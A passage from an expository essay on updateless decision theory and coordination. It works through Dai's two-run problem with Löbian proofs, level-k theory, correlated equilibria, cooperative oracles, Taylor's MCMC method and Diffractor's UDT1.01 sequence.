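His doubt makes sense if prediction means simulation. If each program simulates the other, neither finishes. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps needs a starting guess. If it guesses that everyone says A, the best reply is B, the best reply to B is A, and so on. Two programs that start from this guess and reason to the same depth therefore give the same answer and fail. They succeed only if one goes an odd number of steps further than the other. If the starting guess is AB, every further step confirms it, but that guess already solves the problem.

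Economists use such chains of replies to model how people think, an approach called *level-k theory*. In their experiment, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested whether people start from the same naive guess in different games. If they did, and if the theory were right, students who had to differ from a partner, hide from one or find one should on average have picked the odd box at least a third of the time. They picked it 22% of the time with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predictions to 31% and 28%, still well above the results. A program that uses level-k theory to predict people therefore can't assume that they start from the same guess in different games.

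Mutual prediction works better with proofs. Let program 1 output A if it can prove that program 2 will output B, and otherwise output B. Let program 2 output B if it can prove that program 1 will output A, and otherwise output A. Their code may differ in every other respect, as long as each can read the other's and both use the same formal system. Let S be the statement "program 1 outputs A and program 2 outputs B". If the system could prove S, both programs would find the proofs they need and make S true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The proofs therefore exist, and given enough time to search, the programs find them and output A and B.

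This answers Dai's question of how mutual prediction could work, but the programmers have written AB into both searches. Suppose program 2 instead tries for BA: it outputs A if it can prove that program 1 will output B, and otherwise outputs B. Program 1, still trying for AB, needs a proof that program 2 will output B, so the system would have to prove that program 2's search fails. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it fails to prove something. Program 2's search fails for the same reason, so both programs output B and earn nothing. Mutual prediction lets different programs carry out a policy together, but it gives them no way to choose between AB and BA.

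### Following the best equilibrium alone

Slepnev's method for players who all want the same outcome, which he discussed with Demski in 2018, doesn't need such predictions. He had noticed that if all the players have the same utility function, "everyone using UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility they could have. He claimed that an agent can therefore use UDT without assuming that the others do. In his later version of the rule, which doesn't mention the agent's algorithm, each player follows the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keeps to it however its beliefs change during the game.

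He found this attractive because updateless decision theory had seemed useless in real life. He thought that applying its usual versions to people would require proving detailed theorems about other minds. Under the new rule, the other players don't have to be copies, as long as they are rational enough and have no incentive to cheat.

Another forum member objected that this justifies an agent's assumption that the others use the theory, but the agent still has to assume it. In Psy-Kosh's vote, if all the other deciders have settled on yea, a lone nay costs the charity almost everything. Slepnev accepted the correction and added that he was very unsure about the idea and kept changing his mind. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wondered whether it even made sense.

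The two-run problem strengthens the objection because AB and BA are both best, and which is simpler depends on the language a program uses to describe policies. An agent must therefore rely on the others to break the tie in the same way.

Different programs should sometimes aim for an equilibrium that stands out, even if others pay more. In what economists call *team reasoning*, a player asks "what is it best for us to do?" and does her part, instead of asking what is best for her given what she expects of the others. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* gives an example in which two players are paid only if they choose the same one of three options. Two of the options pay each player 10 and the third pays 9. Team reasoners may choose the third because it stands out, since two players who each pick one of the 10s at random get only 5 on average.

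The same can happen in the two-run problem. If Omega adds an option C that pays each player $9 when both say it, identical programs should still use AB and earn $10. Programs that are equally likely to favour AB or BA would earn only $5 on average by trying for the $10, so both should say C. By the formula for focal points, trying for the $10 beats C only if each program follows the more popular policy with a probability above about 95%.

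### Why Slepnev left out the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. A lone defector's favorite outcome is the other player's worst, so the players share no ranking from which to pick a best equilibrium. Slepnev's method therefore excludes the dilemma, and he regarded this exclusion as a sanity check on the method. Cooperation in the dilemma requires detailed proofs about the other player to prevent cheating, while nobody gains by cheating in the games his method covers. He was a little worried that the method excluded even the perfectly symmetric dilemma, and suggested leaving that case to a theory of bargaining.

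He also thought the method could cover some players with different utilities, provided that a group of them can jointly secure the highest possible expected utility for each member. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters might get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, while a hunter gets 3 for going after a hare and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Since 4 is the most either can get, the method recommends the stag. But for an individual hunter, the stag has a higher expected payoff than a hare only if the other hunter joins in with probability above 3/4. The extension doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because each twin gets the most by defecting while the other cooperates, and they can't both do that.

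The grid experiments also show that a cue can help little when players are tempted to cheat. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, 100 participants each earned the value of every disc that they claimed and their partner did not. Claiming all the discs could never earn a player less than claiming fewer, but if both players claimed them all, both got nothing. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything. With the nearer-disc cue, players could expect to collect only about 43% of the available money, compared with about 40% without it.

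### Traffic lights and numbers

Two drivers at a crossing face a problem like the two-run problem, but with a conflict of interest. Suppose a driver gets 2 for going while the other waits and 1 for waiting while the other goes. If both wait they get nothing, and if both go they lose 10 each. Without a signal, two drivers who behave alike are in equilibrium when each goes with probability 2/13, and each averages about 0.15. A traffic light that shows green to one and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green, raises the average to 1.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, because a driver who sees green expects the other to wait and a driver who sees red expects the other to go.

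This is a *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a pair of recommendations from a known probability distribution μ and gives each player one. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the other obeys. For a player to whom the device recommends a, this means that for every alternative a′,

Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summed over the other player's recommendations b,

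where u is the player's utility. In the two-run problem, a device could recommend AB half the time and BA half the time. A player who hears "A" knows that the other has heard "B", so obeying earns $10 and disobeying earns nothing.

In the discussion of Bunthut's penny games, one reader argued that correlated equilibrium often describes such situations better than Nash equilibrium because the world is full of things players can use as signals. Drivers without traffic lights, for example, would find another signal. He suggested that this might help explain why people once read animal entrails. Bunthut was suspicious because the signals in a correlated equilibrium already have a meaning. The reader answered that players who learn from repeated play can use the game's history as their signal. Dai's players have no history, so they can't do this.

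Omega's numbers are a signal because whoever sees 1 can be sure that the other sees 2. They are not yet recommendations, since nothing about the number 1 means "say A". The players still need a convention for turning numbers into letters, just as drivers need to know that red means stop. A traffic light would work equally well if all drivers went on red and waited on green, but it fails when drivers with opposite conventions meet.

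If Omega gave the players explicit recommendations instead of numbers, they would still need some convention. Suppose Omega whispers "A" to one player and "B" to the other. They win if both obey or if both do the opposite, and lose only if one obeys and the other doesn't. Obeying is a much stronger focal point than pairing red with circle, so different programs would probably succeed, but they would still depend on reading the signal the same way.

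### A shared oracle

Demski hoped that *cooperative oracles* could extend the advantages of UDT1.1 to agents with different code and even different goals. Cooperative oracles build on the earlier idea of a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can ask about one another's outputs, even when those programs consult the same oracle. It randomizes some answers where necessary to keep them consistent. If each player asks what the other will do and gives its best reply, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium might be a poor one. In the two-run problem, both players could end up flipping separate coins and averaging $5.

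A cooperative oracle was meant to select a better equilibrium. As Demski described it, agents would maximise expected utility using the oracle's probabilities, and would end up close to a Nash equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. In the two-run problem, this rules out the equilibrium in which both players flip coins. AB and BA both remain, but the players no longer have to choose between them separately, because the same oracle leads program 1 to expect B and program 2 to expect A, or the reverse.

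Slepnev had lost his enthusiasm for this approach. He thought an oracle would need "a will of its own" that pulled players towards better outcomes to get them beyond mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so he saw it as another solution imposed on them from above. He expected game theory to produce many different solutions, as he thought had happened with programs that prove things about each other. Demski also gave this a significant probability, but was more hopeful. His proposal was less ambitious than Slepnev had assumed, since it left the players in Nash equilibria and so did not promise cooperation in the dilemma. It would be enough for the two-run problem, provided both programs consulted the same oracle. If two programmers each built their own approximation of the oracle, one could again favour AB and the other BA.

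## Many inputs: the cost of choosing a whole policy

UDT1.1 solves the two-run problem by comparing four policies. With more inputs, such a comparison soon becomes impossible. In the Alignment Forum sequence *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. The title refers to a theory meant to fall between UDT1 and UDT1.1.

In Diffractor's setting, an agent repeats two steps n times: it acts, then receives an observation. The observations so far make up its situation, which corresponds to the input in Dai's problem. A policy assigns an act to every possible situation. If each observation is 0 or 1 and n is 3, the agent may have to act in seven situations: at the start, after 0 or 1, and after 00, 01, 10 or 11. With two possible acts in each, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

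| Steps | Situations | Policies | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | Far less than a second |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | About 9 × 10¹⁸ | About 290 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10³⁰⁸ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

Each extra situation doubles the number of policies. An extra step roughly doubles the number of situations, so it more than squares the number of policies. With a acts and o observations, there are roughly a^(oⁿ) policies over n steps. This growth is doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

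The agent can't plan for each situation separately, because the environment may respond to the whole policy. If something predicts the agent's behaviour, what the agent observes can depend on what it would have done in a situation that never arises. The two-run problem fits this setting with a small change. A coin decides whether a single agent sees 1 or 2, a predictor works out what the agent would have answered to the other number, and the agent gets $10 if the two answers differ.

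### Why no shortcut works everywhere

Suppose an environment rewards exactly one of the 128 three-step policies. An agent that has tested 100 policies without success has learned nothing about which of the other 28 is rewarded. Searching all 128 in random order takes 64.5 tests on average. With ten steps, the average would be about 5 × 10³⁰⁷. Since any policy could be the rewarded one, Diffractor concluded that no method can do notably better than exhaustive search unless we restrict the environments.

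This argument applies only if the agent has to test policies to learn about the environment. If Omega tells it which policy wins, it doesn't need to search. But an agent ready for *any* environment needs a description that gives the probability of each observation in each situation under each policy. For ten steps, that description contains over 10³¹¹ numbers. Diffractor complained that UDT1.1 requires this much information in the problem's description, with no explanation of how the agent would get it.

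Choosing a joint policy can be hard even without a predictor, when the environment responds only to what the team members actually do. If the members all receive the same reward but each see only part of what is going on, finding even an approximately optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete, as Sokota (2020) notes in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*. This means no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Some cases may still be easy, and Sokota also reports significant progress in building strong teams over the previous decade.

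### Builders who cannot meet

One of Diffractor's examples is an AI that works with clones of itself on a large underwater building site. Radio works badly in water, so the clones would have to keep swimming back to a meeting place to confer. Instead, each works out what the others would do in their situations and what plan would be best for all of them, then does its own part.

If the clones choose their acts one at a time, they may settle on a poor plan. Suppose that some of them find rock at their sites and others find sand, and that all use an old type of connector. The structure would be worth twice as much with a new type, but sections with different connectors don't fit together and are worth nothing. Changing the act for only one kind of ground would therefore ruin the structure, so the clones would have to change both acts at once. With ten kinds of ground, they would have to change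 ten.

An agent could test joint changes as well as single ones, but this soon requires a lot of computation too. In the ten-step setting there are 1,023 ways to change a single act, 522,753 ways to change two and about 178 million ways to change three. Even after testing all of these, the agent can't rule out an improvement that requires four changes.

Practical methods search locally because, as Emmons and colleagues explain, searching through all contingency plans is infeasible in all but the smallest games. This is why gradient methods, which improve a strategy by small steps, are among the most effective in machine learning. In their experiments with random games, a single run of such a search found the best known shared strategy (the best from twenty attempts) up to 93% of the time in the smaller games. This fell to as low as 24% in some larger games and in games that reward matching.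 The best of ten runs from random starting points succeeded at least 87% of the time. Restarting therefore helps a good deal, although all of these games were fairly small.

### Sampling policies instead of listing them

Jessica Taylor asked whether players with a shared payoff could reach the best joint outcome if each changed only its own action. She found a way by adapting Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large set of possibilities by taking random steps. The players go through many rounds, and only the last one counts.

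1. In the opening round, every player picks an act at random.
2. In each later round, a random number that all the players see selects one of them. The others repeat their last acts.
3. If the last round's payoff was U and the lowest possible payoff is U_min, the selected player picks again at random with probability exp(b(U_min − U)). Otherwise it too repeats its last act.

The players are thus more likely to abandon a bad outcome than a good one, and b controls how strongly the payoff affects them. In the long run, each outcome comes up with a frequency proportional to exp(bU). At these frequencies, the players move between any two outcomes equally often in each direction, because a better outcome comes up more often but they leave it less readily, and the two effects cancel. Taylor proved that a large enough b brings the long-run average payoff as close as we like to the maximum.

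In the two-run problem, AB and BA have a total payoff of 20, and AA and BB have 0. If b is 0.2, the policies that differ each have a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and those that match each have a weight of 1. The chance of a difference is therefore

(2 × 54.6) / (2 × 54.6 + 2) ≈ 98%.

When the outputs match, the selected run always picks again and has an even chance of changing its letter. When they differ, it changes its letter less than 1% of the time. The chance that the outputs differ rises from 50% in the first round to 75% in the second, 87% in the third, and about 98% by the tenth.

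Taylor's players can see what everybody did in earlier practice rounds, so they all follow the same sequence. The method therefore doesn't conflict with her theorem in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, which concerns players who choose independently given their readings. Dai's runs never see each other's outputs, so each would have to simulate the whole sequence, including the other's choices, and then give its own part of the policy.

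The two simulations must therefore run for the same number of rounds and use the same random seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random-looking numbers. If the seeds are unrelated, each run averages $5, as when the runs flip separate coins to choose between AB and BA. If the designer writes one seed into the shared program, both runs finish with the same policy. About 98% of seeds lead to $10 for each run, and the rest lead to nothing. As under UDT1.1, each run chooses a whole policy while ignoring its input, but it samples policies instead of comparing them all.

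### What a larger b costs

In Dai's problem, raising b only helps, because a run can always leave a match by changing one letter. Raising b is riskier in the variant where AB is worth 20 in total and BA only 10. Only one run can change in a round, so the runs must pass through a match to get from BA to AB.

| b | Long-run share of rounds at AB | Long-run share of rounds at BA | Average number of rounds to get from BA to AB |
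|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 12% | 34 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 2% | 222 |
| 1 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | About 88,000 |

A reader of Taylor's post made the same point in general terms. If b is high enough for a nearly optimal result, the players explore very little and may take a long time to find the best outcome. Taylor answered that she was trying to solve the theoretical problem and that a correct formal theory would be valuable even if it took exponential time to run. She added that ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo is considerably more efficient but requires the agents to work out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

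Sampling also doesn't avoid the search for a single winning policy. If we treat each of the seven situations in the three-step example as a player, and all policies but one score zero, the players change acts at random until they find the winner. This takes an average of about 304 rounds, compared with 64.5 tests if we try the policies one by one without repeats. Sampling helps when some losing policies score higher than others and so guide the search.

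### When separate choices are enough

Other posts in Diffractor's sequence ask which environments let an agent choose each act separately. It can do so if the total payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one act, as in Dai's urn example. To see why the two-run problem is different, let x be the probability that run 1 outputs A and y the probability that run 2 does. The total expected payoff is

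20x(1 − y) + 20(1 − x)y = 20x + 20y − 40xy.

Without the last term, both runs should output A. Because of that term, raising x helps only if y is below 1/2, so run 1 has to estimate y, just as a causal theorist does.

Diffractor calls an environment *locally affine* if the effect of an act on the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes elsewhere. Describing such an environment takes far fewer numbers, because you only have to specify the effect of each act in each situation, not of each whole policy. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in the sequence, suggests that an agent could simplify further by tracking only how its acts affect its expected utility. For example, it might believe that refusing to reveal secrets generally raises its expected utility, without knowing in which situations the gain occurs.

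| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed, with a acts and o observations | With two of each and ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of every policy in every situation | About oⁿ⁺¹ × a^(oⁿ) | Over 10³¹¹ |
| The effect of every act in every situation on every other situation | About a × o²ⁿ⁺¹ | About 4 million |
| The effect of every act in every situation on expected utility | About a × oⁿ | About 2,000 |

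The last figure still doubles with every step. Grouping similar situations could make the growth polynomial, but Diffractor didn't know a principled way to group them.

Even in a locally affine environment, the agent may not be able to treat its choices separately. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. The chance of each observation varies in a straight line with p, but the expected payoff is

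0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The agent does best by fighting a quarter of the time, which gives it 0.5625. Always taking the safe option gives it 0.5, and always fighting gives it 0.

Diffractor proposes that an agent estimate its present policy, work out which act it would be slightly better to take more often, and take that act. In the Surprise Game, the agent fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. As long as its estimate remains accurate, it should stay close to a quarter. In the two-run problem, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. If both runs estimate x at 0.6 and y at 0.4, run 1 outputs A and run 2 outputs B. If they estimate both at 0.4, they both output A and earn nothing.

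Diffractor accepted that this approach might miss the best policy but expected it to find a fairly good one, because gradient methods tend to work well when there are very many quantities to adjust. That may be true in many environments, but not in the building-site example, where every small change makes the structure worse.

### Choosing before one knows enough

Another objection, which more computing power wouldn't answer, is that UDT1.1 chooses its policy at the outset, when the agent knows least. It may therefore commit to a bad policy or fail to foresee situations that matter.

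Suppose that Omega pays the two runs for matching answers if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and for different answers if it isn't. At the start, the agent hasn't tested the number and gives each possibility an even chance. AA, BB, AB and BA are then each worth $5 a run. If both runs test the number before choosing a policy, each gets $10. An agent with more time to think can adapt its choice to what it finds, which an agent choosing early can't do. In general, for an unknown fact x and an act or plan y,

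max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)],

where f is the payoff and E the average over what x might be. In this example, the left side is $5 and the right side is $10.

The agent could instead make a plan that covers both results of the test. With four combinations of number and result, it has 16 policies to compare, and the best of them earn $10 a run. But it must foresee that it will run the test, and every further calculation with two possible results doubles the number of combinations. Diffractor distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from *unplanned* ones, such as the results of its own later thinking. An agent can't make all its unplanned observations plannable, because finding the best plan requires further calculations, whose results are also observations.

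Postponing the choice creates a problem of its own when something predicts the agent, as in counterfactual mugging. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* discusses a method of updating from Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* theory, which evaluates a policy by its worst result over a set of possible environments. After an observation, the agent also keeps the probability that it would make this observation and the expected utility it would have received if it hadn't, so its later choices agree with its earlier plans. But to calculate these quantities, it must know what its policy does in the situations that did not arise. A run that reads the number 1 would therefore need the output on input 2, which it does not have.

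### Restricting the environments

Diffractor's answer to the problem of early ignorance comes from learning theory, which studies when a single method can learn to perform well in every environment in a class. If the class is too broad, every method fails badly in at least one environment. UDT1.1 as usually stated must cope with every environment that responds to its policy, including those that reward only one policy, and Diffractor blames this requirement for about a decade of slow progress. Diffractor proposes that an agent should assume a narrower class, learn which of its environments it is in, and then make plans that take predictors into account.

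One could object that this abandons updatelessness, since the agent learns before it plans. Diffractor replied that the usual theory appears to avoid learning only because its prior already contains everything the agent would need to learn. This is a fair criticism of UDT1.1, but an agent that must learn before it plans can still lose any benefit that depended on a commitment it hadn't yet made.

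A restricted class can also protect the agent from a trap. If the agent's prior includes an environment that rewards one policy and severely punishes any deviation, anywhere, the agent may follow that policy for ever, because no observation can rule out that its behaviour affects some other branch. A locally affine environment with two acts and two observations limits such influence. If we start with the policy that makes some observation as unlikely as possible, and change its acts one by one to make the observation more likely, each change adds its own effect, and the probability can't rise by more than 1 in total. At most 33 situations can therefore have an influence of 3% each.

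As a rough guide, Diffractor suggests that an agent's influence on the start should dominate its choice only if that influence exceeds the probability of reaching its present situation. The influences add up to at most 1 across all situations, so the agent will on average meet at most one where this happens. It can spend nearly all its time acting on what it has learned.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* also proposes a rule for which beliefs the agent uses. The agent uses its present beliefs for effects on the future. For effects on branches that did not occur, it uses the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that didn't yet know which branch would occur. In the two-run problem, this earlier self is the program before it reads its number, so both runs use the same beliefs. If those beliefs favour AB, the runs output A and B. If they give both letters an even chance on both inputs, they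 provide no reason to choose either letter.

Diffractor claimed to have proved that, whatever an agent currently does in a plannable situation, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The proof relies on assumptions that Diffractor called worryingly strong. It also covers only small changes, so it doesn't show that an agent at BA would move to AB if AB were worth more. According to the sequence's page, the eighth of ten planned posts would give an algorithm, but the page listed only five posts in December 2025.
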